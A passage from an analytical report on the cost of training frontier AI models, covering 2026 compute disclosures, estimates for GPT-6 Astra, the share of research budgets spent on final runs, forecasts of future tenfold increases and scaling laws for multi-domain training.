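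The $5.6 million covers the final training run, which produced the released model. DeepSeek said in the same report that it had left out earlier research and the experiments on designs and data. The figure also leaves out salaries. It is based on the price of renting the cluster of 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used. Buying such a cluster would cost about $61 million at the $30,000 a chip assumed earlier.

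Another company that already knew exactly what to build, and could rent the chips for two months, might train a similar model for about $6 million. That sum would not have paid for the research needed to work out what to build.

### Claude models in 2026

Leading developers rarely publish training compute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a partial figure on 4 December 2026 in a research post on how to measure models' abilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the post that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic confirmed on social media that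 the total includes all post-training, including reinforcement learning.

At the prices used here, pretraining at the 10²⁶ limit costs about $160 million, so most of these models probably cost less than that to pretrain. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so a large amount of it would raise the price per operation.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and those may be the expensive models. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong writer who estimates model sizes from prices and hardware, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP without contradicting the statement. Nesov thought Opus 5.5 probably had too. If the first Fable 5 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure Nesov supposed for illustration, it would have cost about $480 million at 35% utilization and $2 an hour. Ryan Greenblatt, who is quoted in *over eight months of progress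 in two*, had earlier speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of chips that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost about $1.6 billion at the same rates.

Neither number is a measurement. Outsiders have tended to guess high, as Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, complained on the day of the post. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ 8-bit FLOP on the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips. After the disclosure, Nesov cut the chip estimate to about 25,000. Anthropic's statements are consistent with a cost of under $160 million for most Claude models and perhaps $500 million for the largest. Greenblatt's figure is hard to rule out, but it now has less support.

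Kaplan attributes the low totals to better algorithms, which he says have driven most of the recent gains. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever training a model on more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He still called computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A company can therefore spend a great deal on computation even if each training run uses relatively little.

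### Checking the estimate for GPT-6 Astra

A higher figure is circulating for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The Argentine news site Infobae puts the cost of the training run at $500 million to $1 billion, based on 100,000 chips running for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip per hour.

Running 100,000 chips day and night for 90 days takes 216 million chip-hours, which cost $540 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. Running them for 120 days takes 288 million chip-hours, which cost $1.01 billion at $3.50.

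The inputs vary in quality, but the number of chips is well sourced. At the launch on 3 September, OpenAI put it at more than 100,000, at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến*, a Vietnamese news report. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that OpenAI had trained the model on "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72".

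That phrase is easy to misread because an NVLink72 is a cabinet holding 72 chips. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*, gives the number as 100,000 chips, which matches OpenAI's own statement. Soha took Huang to mean 100,000 cabinets, which would hold 7.2 million chips and cost between $39 billion and $73 billion by Infobae's formula. The power supply rules that out. At 140 kilowatts each, the cabinets would draw 14 gigawatts, or 21 with cooling and other overheads. Infobae calculates that 400,000 chips, enough to fill the whole Stargate complex in Texas, need about 1.2 gigawatts.

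Infobae names no source for the 90 to 120 days, and the hourly price is an assumed rental rate for such chips. The chips may not all have been used for this one model for the whole period. The estimate is a reasonable guess at the scale, but it is no more precise than "several hundred million dollars, possibly a billion".

Nearly all of the estimate is rent, though Infobae also calls it an operating cost. With the same allowance for cooling, 100,000 chips draw about 290 megawatts. Over 90 to 120 days they use 630 to 840 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $50–67 million at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 7% to 9% of the estimate, close to the average share that Cottier and colleagues found for energy. If rental prices here are about twice the amortized cost, as they also found, the hardware and energy would cost the chips' owner between $270 million and $500 million.

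Running the formula backwards gives a rough estimate of the training compute. Nvidia rates each of these chips at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. If all of them spent the stated time on pretraining at 15% to 35% utilization, they performed between 3 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, several times the limit that most Claude models stayed under. Any time spent on reinforcement learning would lower the total.

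The same chips show why anyone estimating cost must update a chip's peak speed and price together. A Blackwell chip at $3 an hour costs 50% more than an H800 at $2, but its peak speed is 2.5 times as high. At 35% utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $95 million on Blackwell chips, against $160 million on H800s.

### Reinforcement learning at low utilization

All these conversions use utilization figures for pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs a lower figure because generating text one token at a time is slow and leaves much of each chip idle, but nobody seems sure what that figure should be.

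Denain and Wu put utilization for reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in their main text, but at 1% to 10% in their appendix, which describes the simulation in more detail. They do not reconcile the two ranges.

Suppose a model has 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, which costs $160 million, and a tenth as much reinforcement learning. At $2 an hour, the reinforcement learning costs between $28 million and $112 million using the range in the text, or between $56 million and $560 million using the range in the appendix. It could therefore cost less than a fifth as much as pretraining or more than three times as much. For models that learn heavily from reinforcement learning, this uncertainty is a bigger source of error than the price of chips, and an estimate that gives only total FLOP doesn't show it.

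### How much of the research bill is the final run

R&D compute is all the computation a company uses to develop models. It includes final training runs, experiments at various sizes, generating synthetic data, and training models that the company never releases. Companies almost never say how they divide it among these uses.

Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai of China, had to disclose their total spending on computation for research in their listing documents when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Because a company pays for a model some months before releasing it, Denain and Wu counted the models each company released in a one-year period that began a quarter later than its spending year. They estimated the FLOP each model took, priced the FLOP with the formula,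 and divided the cost by the disclosed total. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about $5 billion for R&D compute in 2024.

Final training runs made up 9.6% of spending on R&D compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

These estimates are uncertain enough that the order of the three companies could easily be wrong. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different values for utilization, price and any FLOP counts that the companies had not disclosed. The largest unknown was Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model, which might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low, because it removes Hailuo's training runs from the numerator but leaves the research on Hailuo in the denominator. For Z.ai, the uncertainty that Denain and Wu assume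 about utilization and price alone would put the share anywhere from about 6% to 25%.

The final runs' share of Z.ai's spending is probably somewhat lower than 12.3%, because its disclosed total covers computation bought from others but omits its own hardware. These shares also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because they fail, need debugging and leave machines idle between runs. If OpenAI's other research had half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but about 17% of the FLOP.

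Still, even at the top of these ranges, the final run accounts for less than half of the spending. The finding that most of the money goes elsewhere is much more certain than any of the three percentages.

The shares from Denain and Wu also differ from the older evidence. They imply a total of 4.4 to 10.4 times the spending on final runs. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of its final training run, based on what was known about GPT-3, two other models of about that size and Meta's computing infrastructure. Part of the gap arises because Cottier and colleagues tried to count only the work that led to one model, whereas a company's whole research budget also pays for failed ideas and future models. Part of it may be a real change, as developers have found uses for computation beyond one long pretraining run.

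If the newer shares applied to DeepSeek-V3, its $5.6 million final run would imply $25–58 million of R&D compute. This is only an illustration, because DeepSeek has not disclosed its research spending and the shares cover a year's models rather than a single model.

### Whether the research grows with the run

Now suppose a developer wants its next final training runs to cost ten times as much. If *s* is the share of R&D compute spending that goes to final runs, and everything else in the research budget grows by a factor *g*, then the whole budget grows by a factor of

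10*s* + *g*(1 − *s*).

| Growth of the other research | OpenAI, 2024 (*s* = 9.6%) | Z.ai (*s* = 12.3%) | MiniMax (*s* = 22.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 3.2 times (√10) | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Depending on *g*, a tenfold increase in spending on final runs could have raised OpenAI's research bill from $5 billion to $9.3 billion or to $50 billion. The choice of *g* affects the total more than anything in the dollar formula.

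There is a decent case for a low *g*, because developers do much of their exploring on small models and use scaling laws to extrapolate to larger ones. The 400 or so models that Hoffmann's team trained to find their scaling law did not need to be as large as Gopher, and the law would have been just as useful for planning a bigger successor.

*g* may be high because some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so a developer must test them at a size not too far below that of the final run. The last and most expensive tests therefore grow with the final run. The little evidence available tends to support this. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost roughly 18 times as much as Z.ai's, and its other research cost about 24 times as much. Staff costs have also grown with scale. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, hardware costs rose 22-fold, and Cottier and colleagues found that the staff's share of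 the total hardly changed, so staff costs rose nearly as fast. They warn against extrapolating this trend from so few models.

Copying also complicates comparisons between companies. OpenAI has to find out what works, while a company some way behind can read the published papers, train on a leading model's outputs, or stop trying alternatives once it learns that something is possible. That company should need fewer experiments and have a higher *s*. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai does not fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If copying does save money, *g* is lower for a company repeating a tenfold step than for the company that took it first.

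Budgets are also limited, and a developer with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between final runs and other research. If OpenAI had tried to spend ten times as much on final runs within its $5 billion for 2024, it would have had about $200 million left for all other research, less than a twentieth of what it actually spent on that research. A laboratory that depends on new ideas would instead find more money, or keep its final runs small and use the chips for experiments. Anthropic's totals for 2026 look more like the second approach.

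## Forecasting the cost of the next tenfold increase

Ten times the compute costs ten times as much only if the developer buys all of it today. Chips do more arithmetic per dollar each year, so a developer that waits *t* years pays

future cost = today's cost × 10 ÷ *g*^*t*,

where *g* is the factor by which computation per dollar grows in a year.

Epoch AI estimates *g* at 1.49. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar grew by an average of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

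The table applies this to two runs priced on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One uses 10²⁶ FLOP and costs about $95 million. The other is GPT-6 Astra, which the outside estimate puts at $500 million to $1 billion. The second column shows the effect of Epoch AI's interval, and the dollar columns use 49%.

| Wait before the larger run | Cost as a multiple of today's run | Ten times a 10²⁶ FLOP run | Ten times GPT-6 Astra |
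|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $950 million | $5–10 billion |
| One year | 6.7 (6.0–7.4) | $640 million | $3.4–6.7 billion |
| Two years | 4.5 (3.6–5.4) | $430 million | $2.3–4.5 billion |
| Four years | 2.0 (1.3–2.9) | $190 million | $1.0–2.0 billion |

It would take almost six years for ten times the compute to cost no more than today's run, with an interval of 4.5 to 7.5 years.

The starting price has to come from current chips. The smaller run costs $160 million on the older H800, but starting from that price would overstate every figure in that run's column by two-thirds, because *g* includes the gain from switching to Blackwell.

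The one-year row is the least reliable because performance per dollar has improved unevenly. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The one-year multiple would be 9.4 with 6% growth and 5 with a doubling.

The 49% is also based on chips' peak speed rather than the useful arithmetic they perform. It covers only the chip, which makes up less than half the cost of a run, so the projection assumes that servers and networks improve at the same pace. However, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits per operation, so moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't count as a gain, and a developer who manages that move saves more than the table shows.

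### How fast developers have moved

Leading developers have taken less than four years between tenfold steps. According to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on 5 November, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At five a year, a tenfold step takes 17 months. Computation per dollar improves about 1.8 times in that period, so each step costs 5.7 times as much as the last.

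Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives a rise in cost of 3.4 times a year, close to the 3.5 on the dashboard. The best-documented measurement is lower. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of hardware and energy for a final training run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The sample was 45 models, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. At cloud prices, the cost grew 2.6 times a year. Over four years, growth of 2.4 times a year multiplies the cost by 33, and growth of 3.5 times a year multiplies it by 150.

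Epoch AI has also split the growth in compute since 2018 into its parts, again using the ten largest models of each period. The number of chips per run grew 1.69 times a year, the length of runs 1.53 times and the speed of each chip 1.41 times. On a logarithmic scale, which makes the parts add up, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. (The three factors multiply to 3.6, short of the 4.2 measured directly, because not every model has data for all three.)

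A developer pays for chip-hours, which depend only on the first two factors. Chip-hours grew by a factor of 2.6 a year (1.69 × 1.53), the same rate as the cloud cost that Cottier's team measured. So the hourly price of a leading chip seems to have stayed roughly level while the chips got faster, and nearly all the growth in cost came from buying more hours.

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

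Epoch AI found, based on 38 models, that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. This growth cannot continue, because a developer that starts a run early commits itself to the chips and methods available then, and a rival that starts later with better ones can finish first.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts training *L* years before it. A longer run gives the chips more time, but the chips and methods are older. If the two together improve at a continuous rate *r*, the value of the run is proportional to

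*L* × e^(−*rL*),

which is highest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year and that hardware per dollar improves 1.35 times. The product is 4.05, its natural logarithm is 1.40, and 1/1.40 of a year is 8.6 months. With the newer hardware figure of 1.49, the best length is 8 months.

Epoch AI estimates that the longest sensible training run is between 6 and 14 months. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around May 2027, though the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029. If GPT-6 Astra trained for 90 to 120 days, as Infobae reported, OpenAI could make its next run at most two or three times as long.

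The limit on run length means a developer needs more chips at once, but it barely changes the rental price of a given run, because 200,000 chips for four months cost about the same as 100,000 chips for eight. To keep compute growing at the old rate with runs of constant length, the developer has to multiply its number of chips by 2.6 each year instead of 1.7. The up-front purchase then grows as fast as the chip-hours, rather than more slowly as before.

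If developers cannot add chips that quickly, then by Epoch AI's factors, compute grows 2.4 times a year instead of 3.6, and the rented cost grows 1.7 times a year instead of 2.6. A tenfold increase in compute would take 2.7 years instead of 1.8. Epoch AI mentions that developers could get around this limit by spreading one run over several sites or by adding newly bought chips to a run already under way.

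### GPT-5 and GPT-6

A trend is weak evidence of what one company will do next. Each whole-numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Continuing the pattern would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released that February.

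Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop mainly to better post-training methods. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they learned to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million. The saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

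OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and produced an even better model. But that would have taken more experiments, which are slower and more expensive on large models, and more high-quality training tasks than OpenAI had. OpenAI also had reason to hurry, because Anthropic's models were better at coding.

OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the company had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000, probably more. Such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when it also needed them for experiments and for serving customers.

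Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more computation in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

Epoch AI predicted in the same article that GPT-6 would go back to using more. Developers had been scaling up reasoning training so fast, by one estimate tenfold every four months, that it would soon cost as much as pretraining and no longer be cheap. The prediction was right. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its largest-ever training run, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips.

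The size of that step is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. GPT-6 Astra's chips have about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so at equal utilization its run was between 1.4 and 8 times as large. Epoch AI also gives a lower estimate for GPT-4.5 of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, marked as low in precision. By that estimate, GPT-6 Astra's run, calculated earlier at 3 to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be 5 to 14 times as large. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would have grown about 13-fold in the 19 months between the two models.

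Other companies' runs also suggest a slowdown. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶. GPT-6 Astra therefore used at most about twice as much compute as a model a year and a half older. Some developer may have completed a larger run without disclosing it, but known runs have not kept up with the fivefold trend since early 2025.

OpenAI has since published the pretraining loss of its models, which shows a similar pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a dip for GPT-4.5, then fell sharply by GPT-6.2. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the pattern is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text. Better algorithms also lower the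 loss, so the recent fall is not a measure of added compute.

### Power, chips and memory

A developer with enough money may still have to wait for the hardware. A run with ten times the compute of GPT-6 Astra's would need a million chips and about 2.9 gigawatts of power if it used the same kind of chip and lasted the same number of days. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), Huang expects OpenAI's next run to use 400,000 chips, though he gave no date. If those were the same kind of chip, reaching ten times the compute would take 7 to 10 months, about as long as a run can sensibly last.

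Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Building 2.9 gigawatts would cost about $110 billion, 11 to 22 times the $5–10 billion rental price of the run. The owner recovers the rest by using the site for other work over the following years. The run can start only after the site has been built, which depends on whether investors will finance it.

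Epoch AI estimates that building a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years, so the one-year row of the table is feasible only for a developer whose site is already well under construction.

The chips used to train GPT-6 Astra had roughly the computing capacity of 250,000 H100s, so a run ten times the size over the same number of days would need the capacity of 2.5 million. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

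The pace of data center construction is consistent with a tenfold increase in capacity about every two years. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, projected that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin could do more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027.

Chip production is growing more slowly than that. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply only while leading developers take a rising share of the world's chips. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic may hold a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on total production.

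At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, a tenfold step takes two and a half years and costs 3.7 times as much as the last one. Goldman Sachs forecasts that yearly spending on AI computing hardware will rise from $494 billion in 2026 to $1,073 billion in 2030, which suggests an even slower pace. If each dollar also buys 49% more computation every year, the amount sold annually would grow about elevenfold in those four years. Training runs that grew at the same rate would take almost four years per tenfold step, and each step would cost roughly twice as much as the last. Scarce supply thus delays the larger run but makes its cost rise less, provided the shortage doesn't push up chip prices.

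*g* might fall below 1.49, and memory is the most likely cause. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies two bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025: high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor. Makers had enough processors. Memory now accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, so a 50% rise in its price would add nearly a third to component costs. Nvidia's large margins could absorb some of that increase. If they did not, *g* would fall and the multiples in the table would rise.

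### The falling price of a fixed ability

The most advanced models are getting more expensive to make, but the cost of any given level of performance is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents a question.

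Prices fall fastest for new abilities. The price of reaching a score falls 75-fold a year when a model first achieves it and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for an ability nobody else offers. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that investors are covering the companies' losses, so some of the fall may come from subsidy rather than technology.

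*The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline in price, of 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes much of the recent progress on hard benchmarks to the use of more expensive models. A buyer who always wants the best model may therefore see no fall in price, even as last year's level of ability becomes much cheaper.

These are prices for using a model, so the factor of 13 does not apply to the cost of training one. Based on the evidence about chips, a training run with ten times the compute would cost 6.7 times as much as today's run in the first year. Dividing by 13 would instead make it cheaper than today's run.

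Multiplying Epoch AI's threefold yearly gain in algorithms by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in hardware suggests that the cost of training a model to a given capability falls about 4.5-fold a year. Matching a model that costs $500 million to train today should therefore cost about $110 million in a year and $25 million in two. These estimates are uncertain because the interval for the algorithmic gain runs from twofold to sixfold a year. If the measured trends continue, the most expensive training run will cost 6 to 12 times as much in two years as it does today.

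### How earlier forecasts turned out

The forecasts that have held up best separated the price of computation from how much of it developers would choose to buy. In *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), Daniel Dewey estimated that the largest future runs would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion. He based the lower figure on physics and space projects and the upper one on the Manhattan and Apollo programmes. Such budgets would buy 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP, most plausibly 20 to 50 years ahead.

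Dewey's assumption about hardware has held so far. He started from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 and noted that this had historically risen tenfold every five to ten years. Today's figure is about 10¹⁸. Spending reached his projected budgets much sooner than he expected, as one run may have cost $1 billion after only five years. If FLOP per dollar grows 49% a year, $1 billion would buy 10²⁸ FLOP around 2032, about a decade before the start of his forecast period. The weakest parts of his forecast were the assumption that algorithms would not improve significantly and the split between parameters and data, which he took from the 2020 scaling law and flagged as out of date within a year.

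In January 2023, Epoch AI forecast that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion, and that the figure would then grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost around $500 million. The forecast implies about $600 million for 2026, which falls inside the estimated range for GPT-6 Astra. Extending the 2023 study's own trend line from the $3.3 million it had calculated for the costliest run in its data would have given only about $100 million for 2025. Its author instead raised the starting cost to correct for known biases and used judgement to slow the growth, and both changes made the forecast more accurate.

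The same month, *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023) estimated that training a dense model would cost about $300 million at 1 trillion parameters and about $30 billion at 10 trillion. Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, called the larger model impractical on the hardware of the time. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. On Nvidia's A100 chips at $1.50 an hour and 60% utilization, that would cost $27 billion, which supports his estimate.

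Hardware has since improved as expected. The same run would cost about $11 billion on Blackwell chips, even at 35% utilization. It would occupy all of Colossus 2 for about nine months, so it is now just about possible.

The assumption that a model so large would be dense proved wrong, and Patel himself expected developers to find ways round the wall. In August 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 repeated an unconfirmed social-media leak that GPT-6 has 10 trillion parameters (*OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, 2026). If the number is correct, the model is almost certainly a mixture of experts, because a dense network of that size could train on only 5 to 15 trillion tokens with 3 to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about one token per parameter. Neither the leak nor similar reports about other 2026 models can support a cost estimate, because they don't give the number of active parameters.

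Cottier and colleagues forecast in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, assuming that cost kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. Counting energy and the hardware's loss of value, GPT-4 cost $40 million in March 2023, and that growth rate would bring the cost to about $860 million in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra probably cost $270–500 million on the same basis, which implies growth by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1 a year. If growth returned to 2.4, the cost would pass a billion dollars between mid-2027 and early 2028, so the forecast looks slightly early. At rental prices, the measure most people quote, the forecast looks about right, since GPT-6 Astra may have reached a billion dollars already.

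Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the boldest of these predictions. He said in interviews in 2024 that training runs costing $10 billion, and eventually $100 billion, could arrive within about three years. No known run has come near $10 billion. The leading models of the time had cost about $100 million to train, so a $10 billion run by 2026 would have required cost to grow about tenfold a year, roughly three to four times the measured rates. Reasoning methods then gave developers a cheaper way to improve their models, and Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below 10²⁶ FLOP. Amodei was much closer on companies' total spending on computation. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but that sum covers experiments and customers' requests as well as training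 runs.

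## What it costs to train one model on many subjects

A developer that wants good results in *K* domains can train a separate model for each, which costs *K* times as much as training one if the domains are equally demanding, or train one model on all of them. The cost of the shared model depends on how much training on one domain improves results in others (transfer) and how much it worsens them (interference). Transfer lowers the cost, while interference raises it because the developer has to add parameters or data to repair the damage.

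A simple formula puts both effects into one exponent:

*C*(*K*) = *C*₁ × *K*^γ,

where *C*₁ is the cost of training a model for one domain, and *C*(*K*) is the cost of a shared model that is just as good in each of the *K* domains. If γ is 1, the shared model costs the same as *K* separate ones. It costs less if γ is below 1 and more if γ is above 1. The table shows the effect for ten domains when a model for one domain costs $100 million. The exponents are illustrations, not measurements.

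| γ | Cost of ten domains, as a multiple of one | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | $320 million |
| 1 | 10 | $1 billion |
| 1.3 | 20 | $2 billion |

Nobody has to pay the $2 billion, because ten separate models would cost half as much. Assuming that each added domain adds a comparable cost means assuming that γ is about 1. In an experiment, γ is the logarithm of the factor by which compute grew, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the number of domains grew.

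### Early measurements

*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) named the interference between languages the "curse of multilinguality". The researchers trained networks of a fixed size to fill in missing words in 7 to 100 languages, then tested whether the networks could tell if one sentence logically followed from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 helped, especially in languages with little text. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language, and the overall score dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100.

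Adding parameters recovered some of the lost performance. When Conneau and colleagues made the network 25% wider, a model trained on 30 languages matched the one trained on 7. The wider network had about 1.6 times as many parameters in its layers and covered more than four times as many languages. For 100 languages, even a network 50% wider than the original was not enough. The team attributed this to the vocabulary, because every model had to divide the same 150,000 tokens among its languages.

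Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of data. They pretrained models on ordinary text, trained them further on the programming language Python, and compared them with models of the same size that had seen only Python. They then worked out how much extra Python the second group would have needed to catch up. When Python was scarce, the answer followed

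*D*_T = *k* × *D*_F^0.18 × *N*^0.38,

where *D*_T is the Python that the earlier training was worth, *D*_F is the Python actually used, *N* is the number of parameters and *k* is a constant. A model ten times larger gets 2.4 times as much benefit from the same text, about the same gain as from 100 times as much Python. For a model of 40 million parameters with 300,000 characters of Python, the text was worth roughly 1,000 times as much Python as the model had.

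Transfer helps most when the model is large and the new domain has little data. When Python data was plentiful, the smallest models did worse if they were pretrained on text than if they were trained on Python from the start. Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python as the new domain and did not tune the training settings for it, so the exponents may not apply elsewhere.

The change from interference to benefit as models grow is clearest in work at Meta. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, code and molecules. They trained models of 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters on single kinds of data and on seven pairs. For a pair, they fitted

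*L* = (*L*₁ + *L*₂)/2 − *S* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the losses of two separate models of the same size. *S* is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms are interference, and they shrink as parameters and tokens increase. Once they add up to less than *S*, the shared model is better on average than the two separate ones.

At the crossing point, a shared model does as well as two specialists of its own size that each train on half the tokens. The total compute is the same, so γ is exactly 1. For speech and text, the fit predicted that the crossing point that needs the least compute is at 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this by training a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it did reach the crossing point. A run at the predicted point takes 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP,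 about a fortieth of GPT-3's training compute. It would cost about $12,000 on H800 chips at 35% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. For this pair, at least, interference outweighs transfer only in runs that are very small by present standards. The team did not test any other pair at that scale.

DeepMind's Gato handles far more varied tasks with a single set of parameters. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained it on 604 tasks, including playing games, captioning images, chatting and controlling a robot arm. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), Gato did worse than specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning, but about as well as the best earlier system in robotics. After further training on an unfamiliar task, it usually beat a version trained on that task alone. These results compare scores rather than training costs, so they give no value for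 γ.

### Doubling the number of languages

Languages are convenient for measuring γ, because researchers can count them and give each one the same test. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, report 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For the runs on the number of languages, they used mixtures of 4 to 50 languages with the same number of tokens for each. They fitted Chinchilla's formula with *K*, the number of languages, added to both penalties:

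*L* = *L*∞ + *A* × *K*^φ/*N*^α + *B* × *K*^ψ/*D*^β.

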